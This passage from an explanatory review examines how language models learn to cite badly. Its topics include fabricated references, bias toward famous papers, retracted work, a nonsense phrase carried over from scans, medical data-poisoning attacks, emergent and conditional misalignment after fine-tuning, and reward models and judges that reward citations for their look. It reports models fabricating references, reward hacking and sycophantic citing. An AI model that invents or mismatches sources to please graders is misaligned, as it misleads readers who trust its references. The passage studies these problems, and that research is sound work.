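A model also writes a reference one token at a time, which can turn scattered citation errors into fabricated references. Suppose that 40 papers correctly cite a study by Lee and 60 others each cite a different wrong paper, 45 of which have a first author named Wang. The study by Lee is the most likely reference, but "Wang" is the most likely first word. A model that always picks the most likely token will write "Wang", and the 45 Wang papers are then equally likely. It may then combine one paper's coauthors with another's title.

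### A preference for famous papers

To show that a model learned a bad citation from human authors, researchers would need a claim for which papers often cite the wrong source. They would then have to find that a model cites the same source for that claim, and does so less often when those papers are left out of its training data. The 1980 letter would make a good test case. No such study seems to exist, and most of the available evidence is about which references models prefer.

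In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, without letting it search. Of the 100 references, 15 were correct in every detail, 68 described real papers but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. Across 81 references to real papers, the reference's similarity to the true record rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75). GPT-4.1 began to recall references more reliably at about 90 citations, and reproduced them almost word for word above about 1,250 citations.

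The model's titles and first authors became steadily more accurate as citation count rose, while its coauthors and journals stayed mostly wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. Its years were no more accurate for famous papers than for obscure ones, and Niimi suggests that it guesses a year when the topic was popular. The model made mistakes even about famous researchers. In one reference, it credited the inventors of generative adversarial networks, a well-known method for producing images, with a review article that does not exist.

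Niimi tested one model in one field and used citation counts as a proxy for how often a reference appears in the training data, which OpenAI does not disclose. The result is good evidence that models recall common references better, but it doesn't show that they imitate bad citing, because Niimi did not ask the model to support any claim. Still, frequent citation should make a misused source easier to recall too. If the thresholds hold in medicine, the 1980 letter, with 608 citations, is well within the range where a model starts to recall a reference.

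Models also suggest highly cited papers more often than authors cite them. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o the details and abstracts of 10,000 papers and asked it to suggest as many references as each paper had, 274,951 in all. Between 40% and 50% of its suggestions matched a real paper. About 90% of those were among the 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

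Memory could explain part of this. If a model can correctly recall only famous papers, the suggestions that exist will mostly be famous. To test for this, the team compared the suggested papers that exist with an equal number of the most cited works in each paper's own reference list. The model's choices still had more citations.

An earlier study by the same group, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2025), used a task closer to the way authors use citations. The researchers hid the references in the introductions of 166 machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to fill them in. The real papers it suggested had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the references the authors had chosen. Differences in publication year, venue, title length or number of authors did not explain the gap.

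Authors also favor famous papers, so these results show that models imitate this preference and exaggerate it. The exaggeration could come from picking the most likely reference. If 30 of 100 papers cite one famous work and the other 70 each cite something different, a model at low temperature will cite the famous work every time. Neither study checked whether the suggested papers supported a claim. In the larger one, the suggestions were about as close in content to each paper as its real references were. But a paper can be close in content to a claim without supporting it, as the blood-pressure trial is to the claim about strokes.

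A model's choice of references can also depend on details unrelated to their content. For *Who Gets Cited?* (2026), Jiangen He gave four models a paper's abstract and some of its real references with invented author names, and asked them to choose the most relevant ones. Only the apparent gender of the names varied. When one gender outnumbered the other, GPT-4o chose papers with male names more often than the same papers with female names. When the numbers were equal, no model showed a significant preference. Human authors also cite women less, so GPT-4o may have learned this from its corpus, but the experiment does not identify the cause. It also doesn't show that models cite unsupportive sources, since every candidate came from the paper's own reference list.

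### Less criticism than authors write

Models differ from authors in how they use citations as well as in which works they cite. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed about 64,000 citing sentences, one at a time, from 1,746 papers from three computational linguistics conferences in 2025. They asked six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, to write a replacement for each sentence and choose as many works to cite as the original had. The models saw the surrounding sentences, the section heading, and the paper's title, venue and year. Another model then labeled each sentence as supporting the cited work, contrasting with it or merely mentioning it.

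Authors wrote contrasting citations 19% of the time, and the models 10.7–17.2%. Where the author had contrasted, the models kept the contrast in only 35–51% of cases and wrote something supportive in 12–31%. They turned supportive sentences into contrasting ones 4–8% of the time. When the models did write a contrasting citation, they chose works 1.6–3.3 years older than the ones authors chose. Live web search barely changed GPT-5.1's tone.

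Some of this follows from the design. An author knows which earlier result the new paper contradicts, but the neighboring sentences may not reveal it. A model that has to guess does best by guessing the more common kinds of citation, so contrasts should become rarer for the same reason that unusual references do. Guessing should also have made supportive citations rarer, because authors wrote them only 21% of the time. But five of the six models wrote more of them, up to 41%, which guessing does not explain.

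The models therefore did not simply imitate researchers in this field. Liu and colleagues suggest a link to *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to be too agreeable, which would point to post-training as a cause. They also suggest that famous papers may appear mostly in positive contexts in the training data, but they did not test either idea. The labels are also uncertain because the labeling model agreed only moderately with human readers (κ = 0.60), although a second labeling model found even fewer contrasts in the models' sentences.

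The finding matters for citation support because a sentence that cites a work approvingly can misreport it if an author would have cited it as a competitor or a contrary result. The study did not check the sentences against the cited papers, so it does not show how often this happened.

### Which sentences need a source

Models also learn where to expect a citation. Wikipedia's editors tag unsupported statements with "citation needed", and these tags are common in training text. Ando and Harada (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences*, tested whether models had learned the editors' habit. They paired Wikipedia sentences that carried different kinds of editorial tag and asked 402 people which sentence in each pair should have a citation. They had 2,596 pairs after cleaning the data, and asked 11 models the same question.

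| Who chose | How often they chose the "citation needed" sentence | Difference relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58.7% | |
| Llama 70B | 74.8% | +27.4% |
| DeepSeek | 73.5% | +25.3% |
| Claude | 70.1% | +19.5% |
| GPT-5 | 68.6% | +16.9% |
| Mistral Large | 61.2% | +4.3% |
| Command R+ | 60.4% | +2.9% |

The differences in the last column are relative, so Llama 70B's 27.4% corresponds to 16 percentage points. Every model except the smallest chose these sentences more often than people did. All the models chose sentences with numbers and sentences with personal names less often than people did.

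Ando and Harada attribute the preference for tagged sentences to Wikipedia in the training data, but they did not examine or change any model's corpus. The models might instead have been better at recognizing what needs a source. Experienced editors chose the tags, and each pair had only one human judge, so a model that agrees with the editors and not the judge may be right. The tagged group also includes medical claims, which both people and models tend to treat as needing a citation.

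The attempt to correct the models gives little support to the Wikipedia explanation. The researchers used *direct preference optimization*, a post-training method that teaches a model to favor answers people preferred over ones they rejected. Agreement with people rose by 9–12% in three models but fell slightly in Mistral Small and Llama 70B, even though Llama 70B had shown the strongest preference for tagged sentences and so had the most to correct.

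If the models did learn from the tags, they imitated the common and sensible practice of asking for a source where one is missing. The possible harm is that a model will learn that certain kinds of sentence should have a reference, without learning to find one that supports them. This experiment did not test for this harm, because the models never had to supply a source.

### Retracted papers and a nonsense phrase

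Because retractions often come years after publication, a model will usually have processed far more sentences that treat a retracted paper as valid than notices that withdraw it. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) tested three downloadable models without web access on 161 retracted papers. These papers had attracted exceptional attention online, so the models had an unusually good chance of having learned about the retractions.

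Given the title and abstract, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B answered that 82% of the papers had not been retracted. The figure was 84% for Google's Gemma 3 and 88% for DeepSeek R1. Across 34,070 papers that journals had not retracted, the models wrongly reported a retraction in about 0.1% of usable answers, even when they had the full text.

The models had learned something about retractions, because all three identified the same 14 papers, and chance would have produced about one such match at most. But Thelwall told them to answer "from its title and abstract", and they often replied that the text did not mention a retraction, so some of them may have followed the instruction instead of using what they had learned in training. Thelwall also did not ask them to cite anything. The result fits the idea that a model learns the common treatment of a paper and misses the rare correction, but it doesn't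 show that models copy authors who cite retracted work.

The clearest case of a model repeating a specific error from the scientific literature is the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy." *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s, whose scans joined words from neighboring columns. The phrase later appeared in Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained it.

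The researchers gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. The researchers compared what is public about these models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl.

A phrase from so few papers can survive in a model because predictions depend on the context. Millions of documents mention scanning electron microscopy, but very few contain the words that came before the error in the 1950s papers. The training data may have had no other phrase following those words. A rare bad citation could survive in the same way if nearly every paper that makes a narrow claim cites the same wrong source.

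Pretraining rewards completing a passage as it appears in the corpus, so the test shows memory of the error more than a general habit of using it. Snoswell and colleagues also compared finished models that differ in size and design as well as in training data, so the route through Common Crawl is an inference. Still, this is evidence that an error can pass from scientific papers into a model and persist in later models. Of the results here, it comes closest to showing imitation of bad scholarship, though it does not involve a citation.

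## Does poor text in the corpus change what a model does?

The nonsense phrase from the 1950s suggests that a model can pick up a specific error from scientific papers. To test whether mismatched citations make a model cite badly, researchers would have to train models on corpora that differ only in how many citations are mismatched, then check the references the models write. Nobody seems to have done this. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) calls the composition of the training data the most direct explanation for why similar models invent references at very different rates, but it compared finished models, which also differ in post-training. The nearest experiments used other kinds of poor text, including random facts, toxic posts and false medical articles.

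### Two hypotheses

A model trained on papers with bad citations might cite badly in everything it writes. Or it might associate bad citations with one kind of text, and cite badly only when writing something similar.

Suppose that mill papers make up 10% of a corpus and that 60% of their citations are mismatched, against 10% in all other papers. (The 60% is invented, because nobody has measured it.) If all papers have equally many citations, the average rate is

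0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.15

If the habit of mismatching citations spreads to everything the model writes, 15% of its citations will be mismatched. If the model instead learns to associate the habit with the style of mill papers, the rate will stay at 10% in clean prose and reach 60% in prose that reads like a mill paper.

For cases in between, let w be the probability, given the text so far, that the text is a mill paper. A model that matches its training data will then have a mismatch rate of 0.10 + 0.50w. With no clues, w is 0.1 and the rate is 15%. In clearly clean prose, w might be 0.01, for a rate of 10.5%. In a draft full of mill-like phrases, w might be 0.9, for a rate of 55%.

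A model can lower its pretraining loss by distinguishing the two kinds of paper. A model that only had to predict whether each citation is mismatched would have an average loss of 0.42 if it always gave a probability of 15%, and 0.36 if it used the right rate for each kind of paper. A real model predicts the references themselves, so its loss falls by this much only if it has learned something about which works fit a claim.

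Mill papers have a recognizable style, since a small program can detect most of them from titles and abstracts alone. Quotation errors in ordinary papers have no such sign. In the example, 9 of every 15 mismatches are in ordinary papers, so a model that recognized every mill paper would still learn from those nine.

Experiments on fine-tuning give some support to both hypotheses. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations too, which looks like a habit spreading. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a case where the bad behavior depended on context. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes, seemed well behaved on standard tests but misbehaved when the test prompt had a similar educational framing. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers in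 only 0.3–0.4% of cases, even when the prompt resembled the training data.

These models were trained on a concentrated set of bad examples after pretraining, whereas mismatched citations are scattered through a huge corpus. Still, a developer who tests a model's citations only with clean, simple questions could miss a problem that appears when a user pastes in a badly written draft.

### Can a model learn which text to rely on?

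The second hypothesis requires a model to treat some text differently from the rest. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn to absorb more from one source than from another. They took facts about 4,000 famous people, replaced most of the names with random aliases, and then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, in two stages.

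In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases, such as "xyz Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about the aliases, such as "What did xyz do? Queen". Each definition began with one of two random six-character tags. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the second never did. In the second stage, the model trained on new definitions with both tags, all of them correct, and without any questions. Afterwards it answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the first tag. Nothing in the second stage showed which tag was reliable, so the model must have learned this in the first stage.

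The effect was small but clear across 20 repetitions. It became noticeable in models with about a billion parameters, and grew as models got larger and as the tags became more reliable. When the tags were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a definition agreed with the answers. When asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better with a tag it had never seen before than with the reliable one, which remains unexplained.

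A journal's name or a mill's style could work like one of these tags. But "reliable" in this experiment means consistent with the rest of the training text. If one paper misreports a trial and ten others describe it correctly, the model can learn from the disagreement. If most papers misreport it in the same way, there is little disagreement to learn from. The reviews that presented a guess about β amyloid as fact would have looked reliable by this standard. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could mislead a model in the same way. They used only artificial data, and the effect appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition.

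Poor text can also do harm by using up a model's capacity to store knowledge. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained small models on invented biographies and measured how many bits of knowledge they stored per parameter. In one experiment, an eighth of the text described people who each appeared 100 times during training. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that hardly anyone in it appeared twice. This junk text cut the model's capacity for the useful biographies by a factor of 20.

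| Other seven eighths of the text | Times the model met each useful fact | Loss of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Random people | 100 | 20-fold |
| Random people | 300 | 3-fold |
| Random people | 1,000 | 1.3-fold |
| The same 1,000 people over and over | 100 | None |
| Random people, with a special token before each useful biography | 100 | 2-fold |
| Random people, with a special token before each useful biography | 300 | None |

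The baseline in each row is a model trained on each useful fact 100 times and on no junk. The special token helped greatly, even though the model was given no explanation of what it meant.

The junk in this experiment was random rather than false and made up most of the corpus, so the experiment does not show that a model learns to cite badly. It is relevant to citing from memory, which requires a model to store which work reported what. Paper-mill articles made from a template resemble both kinds of junk. Their repeated prose probably does the model little harm, while the gene names and results that change from paper to paper are more like the random people.

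Labels also help with real text. Pretraining usually gives a model no information about where a document came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without it. After 160 billion tokens, a model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7 on ten standard tests, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without the domains. The ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. Without the final stage of training on plain text, the score fell to 50.3.

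The domains also gave users some control over the model. It scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the address of a trivia website came before the question, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Training with random strings instead of domains worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from grouping documents by source, not from what the names mean.

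This suggests that a corpus builder could label papers by journal without judging any journal's quality. Web domains would be too coarse as labels, because every paper in PubMed Central has the same one. Gao and colleagues found that labels with only the ending of the address, such as "org", gave about half the benefit. They ran each experiment once, did not test citations, and did not study how post-training affects this benefit.

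Labels can also hurt a model's performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on text generated by artificial grammars, with and without labels for the type of grammar. The models trained with labels were worse at inferring the type from a short prompt, but caught up when the prompt was longer. People often ask chatbots for references in a single sentence, so a model trained with journal labels may have trouble inferring which citation standard the answer calls for.

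### When a small amount of bad text matters

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing false scientific content. The team trained models from scratch on the Pile, replacing some of the text with articles containing medical misinformation. For six models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 31.4 billion tokens, false articles made up 0.5% or 1.0% of the text. In another test, the team replaced only 0.001% of the text, or one million of 100 billion tokens, with 2,000 false articles about vaccines. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8%, according to a news report that quotes the paper (Tangermann, *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*). The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks.

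The fabricated references that entered four archives in 2025 come to about 7 million tokens, or 0.0025% of a corpus the size of Common Corpus's scientific part. They would not necessarily do as much harm as the 2,000 articles, which all concerned the subject on which the team tested the model. Fabricated references are spread over every field, and few of them repeat one another. A mistaken citation that hundreds of papers share, such as the misuse of the 1980 letter on addiction, is more like the 2,000 articles. The total amount of bad text probably matters less than its share of what the corpus contains about a particular claim.

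The finding that benchmark scores didn't change applies more directly to citations. Medical exam questions don't require a source, so a model could learn to cite badly and still get the same score.

The supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* sorts the parts of the Pile by how easily someone could plant false text in them. It counts PubMed Central as "stable", on the grounds that peer review and official oversight protect it. That is reasonable if the concern is text that anyone might upload, but peer review offers little protection against paper-mill articles and quotation errors, which have already passed it.

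Not all bad text makes the finished model worse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text fixed and varied the 4chan share from 0% to 25% of the total. Then they tried several ways of making each model less toxic. The table gives toxicity scores on the ToxiGen test, from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

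| What the team did after pretraining | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Told the model to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuned it on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Used direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Steered it weakly | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Steered it strongly | 19.8 | 2.6 |

*Steering* means shifting the model's internal activity, while it writes, along a direction associated with toxicity. Training on toxic posts made the untreated model worse but improved every treated model. Li and colleagues think that a model trained on many toxic posts represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can suppress it without disturbing much else. Consistent with this, a simple classifier reading the model's internal activity detected toxic text slightly better after the model had trained on 4chan. Above 10% toxic data, steering worked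 less well again, and strong steering made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

An earlier study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), found the same trade-off by removing toxic text. Filtering the most toxic 9% of documents out of the Pile lowered the model's score for producing toxic text by 18%, but lowered its score for recognizing such text by only 1%.

The hopeful result may not extend to citations. Toxicity is visible in the words of a post, but whether a citation is mismatched depends on another document. A model could train on a thousand sentences that misreport their sources with nothing in those sentences to mark them as wrong. It can form a concept of a mismatched citation only if it has also learned what the cited works contain. Steering also requires examples already sorted into good and bad, and far fewer of these exist for citations than for insults. Even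 so, a corpus that makes a base model worse can make the finished model better, so measuring only one of them could give the wrong answer.

### Removing bad papers or labeling them

A corpus builder who worries about mill papers can leave them out or keep them with a label. Leaving them out is simpler, and in the example its effect is easy to calculate. Take 10,000 papers, of which 1,000 come from mills, and apply Scancar and colleagues' screening program, with its first-test rates of 87% of mill papers caught and 4.4% of genuine ones flagged. It removes 870 mill papers and 396 honest ones. Of the 8,734 papers left, 130 come from mills, and the average mismatch rate is

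(130 × 0.60 + 8,604 × 0.10) / 8,734 ≈ 0.107

The filter therefore lowers the rate from 15% to 10.7%, close to the best that removing mill papers can achieve. It does nothing about mismatches in honest papers. If the program is biased against Chinese authors, most of the honest papers it removes may be theirs.

A builder would have to remove individual citations to reach those. False alarms are a smaller problem for this kind of filtering than for estimating how common errors are. The hypothetical detector that made errors look twice as common as they are would still work well as a filter. If a corpus had 10,000 citations with 800 major errors, deleting everything the detector flagged would leave 8,360 citations with 80 major errors, a rate of just under 1%. It would also delete a tenth of the sound citations.

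No program has shown that accuracy on real citations. Detectors tend to count a source as support when it only shares a topic with the claim, so they would remove the wheat paper and keep the blood-pressure trial. The cleaned corpus would have fewer bad citations, but the remaining ones would be those that look right.

Labeling poor text keeps it in the corpus, including the honest citations in papers from paper mills, and lets a model learn how it differs from good text. To be useful, the label has to be in the same document as the text it describes. A retraction is a kind of label, but the notice usually appears separately from the paper, and models rarely connect the two. Thelwall found that even when models correctly reported a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it.

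Labeling a bad habit in the training data also doesn't guarantee that the model will show it only when the label is present. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) fine-tuned models on narrow bad behavior with an instruction in front of each example, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When the instruction was removed after training, the models no longer behaved badly in general, but they still showed the narrow behavior. If citations work the same way, labeling bad ones might keep a model from becoming careless in other respects but not from citing badly. An instruction that named the narrow behavior instead of general malice might have worked better, though.

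*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used a made-up "quarantine" token to mark bad text in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. After further fine-tuning on risky advice, prompts that only resembled the training cue brought out bad behavior. Replacing the token with English synonyms, or negating the instruction that contained it, often had the same effect, though results varied widely between training runs. These prompts had produced almost no bad behavior before that fine-tuning. A user who asks a chatbot *not* to cite like a paper mill could conceivably get more bad citations.

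Warnings in the prompt can also fail to stop a model from following an unreliable source. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading which option a predictor had chosen and how often that predictor was right. When the predictor was right 0% of the time, its choice had to be wrong, yet both models became substantially more likely to choose it. Since the warning was in the prompt, the result does not show how a model would treat labels during training.

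Someone also has to choose the labels. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues that ratings of a source's reliability are disputable judgments and should not decide whether a claim is true. Beall's list of predatory journals, for example, was widely disputed. A neutral label such as the journal's name avoids most of this problem, and the experiments with random strings suggest that it would work nearly as well.

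On present evidence, a builder has good reason to remove papers known to be fake, because they are a modest part of the corpus and labelling them may not stop a model from picking up their habits. For journals of uncertain quality, neutral labels look better than exclusion, which would also discard sound research. Neither measure addresses the ordinary misreporting that makes up most of the problem.

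### An experiment that would settle the question

Researchers could answer much of this question by training models on otherwise identical corpora in which 0%, 10% or 30% of citations are mismatched. Inventing several thousand studies for this would be easier than using real papers, because somebody would have to check every real citation by hand to build the 0% corpus. The researchers could write a report of each invented study and a set of papers citing the reports, then mix these into ordinary training text. They would know the right source for every claim, so a program could score the models' citations.

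Researchers could create mismatches by swapping the references of two sentences on the same topic. Each study would be cited as often as before, and only the pairing of claims with sources would change. Swapping within a topic also produces errors like the citation of the blood-pressure trial rather than that of the wheat paper.

To separate the two hypotheses, an experiment should give half the citing papers a recognizable style and put all the mismatches in that half. An overall mismatch rate of 10% then means a rate of 20% in those papers, and 30% overall means 60%. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts, excluding errors the model would make anyway because of poor memory.

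| Mismatches in the corpus | If the habit spreads: any prose | If it stays with the style: ordinary prose | If it stays with the style: marked style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| 30% | 30% | 0% | 60% |

Each corpus should come in two versions, one with a neutral label on the papers in the marked style and one without. If labeling works, the rate should fall in ordinary prose and stay low even when a prompt contains something similar to the label. The researchers should also sample references at more than one temperature, because a low temperature can hide scattered errors that the model has learned.

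Researchers should test every model before and after the same post-training. Li and colleagues' results are one reason, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) provides another. It found that asking for citations raised the rate of invented references in post-trained models and lowered it in models without post-training. Post-trained models invented 68.9% of references when the prompt asked for citations and 47.1% when it asked only for a longer answer. Post-training could therefore shrink, increase or reverse a corpus's effect on a base model.

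The test does not need many citations. Suppose one model's mismatch rate is 15% and another's is 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of citations needed from each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900

The citations must be independent, so each should come from a separate answer. If each answer instead supplies five citations whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the number of citations needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 1,600.

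Training takes the most compute. Two models trained on the same corpus from different random starting points can differ, so 900 citations from one model per corpus would not show whether the corpus or chance was responsible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues repeated their fine-tuning 20 times, but Li and colleagues pretrained only two models for each mixture, and Gao and colleagues one. Three mismatch rates, each with and without labels, make six corpora, so even five runs of each would mean pretraining 30 models. This is feasible at the size of Olmo-1B, since Li and colleagues needed less than 12 hours on 16 chips for each run. But models that small may be poor at linking claims to sources, and a finding of no effect could mean only that they had learned too little about the sources for mismatches to matter.

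## How readers and automatic graders reward the look of a citation

A model might learn to cite for appearance even if every reference in its pretraining data were sound. After pretraining, developers train it towards answers that people or other models prefer. Those judges may never open the sources, and if they favor answers that look well sourced, this training could teach the model the habit.

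### From preference to reward

Post-training usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Training on preferences comes next. People, or a language model standing in for them, compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers can use these choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives any answer a score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) describes the usual method, which follows a formula by the statisticians Bradley and Terry. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that a judge prefers the first is

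P = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

If two answers have equal scores, a judge has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to 73%. Developers fit the scores to the judges' choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Direct preference optimization, the method that Ando and Harada used, trains the model on the judged pairs without a separate reward model. Developers can also reward correct final answers or citations that pass a check, but these rewards raise different problems.

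Judges choose between answers without giving a reason. Suppose careful answers tend to have more references, so the preferred answer in most pairs has more of them. A reward model can then predict many choices by counting references, which is much easier than checking whether they support the claims. Reward models already overvalue other surface features, including length, paragraph breaks, bold type and exclamation marks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links such biases to differences in these features between preferred and rejected answers in the training data.

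### What readers prefer

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, studied the general public's preferences. Visitors to their website asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and voted for one. The team collected 12,652 votes in seven weeks and added features of the answers to the Bradley–Terry formula. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the chance that an answer one unit ahead on the team's normalized scale beats an otherwise equal answer.

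| What the answer has more of | Coefficient | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 | 58% |
| Citations | 0.209 | 55% |
| Citations that support their claims | 0.285 | 57% |
| Citations to irrelevant pages | 0.273 | 57% |

Irrelevant citations helped an answer almost as much as supporting ones, while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. These results come from only about 800 conversations, in which the researchers used a Google model to compare each claim with the cited page. When they looked at the irrelevant citations, they found that some pages were loosely related to the claim and some claims went slightly beyond the page. Many were more like the blood-pressure trial than the wheat paper, and a voter would have had to read the source closely to notice the mismatch.

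The votes show a correlation between citations and preference, but some of it may reflect a preference for length. Longer answers usually have more citations, and the team seems to have estimated the effects of length and citations separately. Voters may also prefer answers that cover more of the question, which may need more sources.

Researchers seem to have different tastes. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analyzed 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers chose between two cited answers to a scientific question. With length and content held constant, an answer with one standard deviation more citations was 3.5 percentage points *less* likely to win, while one with more diverse sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. A second set of 169 comparisons showed the same pattern with larger effects. In that set, researchers also marked answers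 down when the citation numbers in the text did not match the reference list, a fault they could see without opening any source.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they counted different things. Hou and colleagues measured diversity by entropy, which equals log₂ n when an answer cites n sources equally often. An answer that cites five works once each has a diversity of 2.32. Citing each work twice doubles the citation count to ten without changing the diversity. So with diversity held constant, extra citations are largely repeats, which researchers disliked. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, which is closer to measuring diversity. Raters in both studies may like to see several different sources.

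Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested the effect of citations on trust with a randomized experiment. Each of 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers were at most three sentences long and came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got links to the top Google results for the answer, and others got random links taken from other people's questions. Even the relevant links were post-rationalizations, because the system searched for them after the chatbot had written the answer.

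Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression, citations added 0.39 points and making them random subtracted 0.27. These results only weakly support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that citations raise trust even when they are random. The net gain from random citations is about 0.13 points, with a standard error of about 0.11 based on roughly 870 ratings of answers with random citations and 1,064 of answers with none, so it could easily be chance. The evidence that relevant citations raise trust is much stronger.

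Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over its number, and they did so for just under 10% of the answers that had citations. They trusted those answers less, although distrust may have made them look. Answers whose random links they had checked averaged 7.55, no better than answers without citations. But finding a random link did not noticeably lower their trust in later answers. Looking at an address would expose only the crudest errors, like the wheat paper.

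Readers can reasonably trust a citation without opening it if most citations support their claims. In Jeong's audit of medical AI agents, most did, and checking every one would take a reader hours. But this shortcut can become less reliable when developers use it as a training target. A citation is good evidence partly because a human writer usually has to find a source before citing it. A model can write one with almost no effort, so training that rewards citations can produce more of them without producing more support.

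### What automatic graders prefer

Human judgments are expensive, so developers often have a language model compare the answers. In 2024, Guiming Chen and colleagues showed that adding fake references to an answer could make such a judge rate it higher, an effect known as *authority bias*. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) used their method to test judges with book references, website references and quotations from famous people.

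More recent tests confirm that signs of authority can sway models. *The Silent Judge* (2025) changed only the label giving an answer's source. Judges preferred answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, and ranked those attributed to a language model or an unknown source lower still. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) found that endorsements influence models more when the endorser has more expertise.

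*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) gave seven models true and false claims, with and without citations. On average, adding a real or fabricated citation made all seven hallucinate more, and the larger models were no more robust. In some conditions, though, fabricated citations made three of the models hallucinate less, by up to 14 percentage points. The models were responding to claims, not grading answers, so this is only indirect evidence about automatic graders.

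Hou and colleagues gave four automatic graders the same pairs of answers that the researchers had judged. All four favored diverse sources more strongly than the researchers did (5.2–7.5 percentage points, compared with 1.8), but they differed on the number of citations. Skywork, a reward model and the only one of the four trained specifically for grading, was 12.8 points less likely to choose an answer with one standard deviation more citations. Llama slightly preferred fewer citations, and the other two had no significant preference.

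The team then introduced errors into the reference list of one answer in each of the 169 pairs from the smaller set. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made the judges 6–20 points less likely to choose the answer. Swapping the web addresses between references, so that each title led to a different work, reduced this likelihood by only 2–4 points, and the drop was significant for only two judges. Wrong past years had a larger effect than future years, even though a future year is impossible. This may be because a random past year makes a reference look old. In *The Silent Judge*, judges favored answers dated 2025 over those dated 1950, though Hou and colleagues saw no significant preference for newer citations in their larger set.

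These judges examined references but had no access to the sources. They could penalize a garbled title but had little chance of catching a real paper cited for something it does not contain. Training on their choices would teach a model to write tidy references, but the references that models invent are usually tidy already.

Training on preferences can also raise the score a judge gives a model without making the model more knowledgeable. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), direct preference optimization raised three models' scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark graded by a language model, by 5–23 points, while their scores on tests of world knowledge fell by 1–2 points. The experiment did not cover citations, but a model needs world knowledge to cite from memory.

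### Why guessing a reference pays

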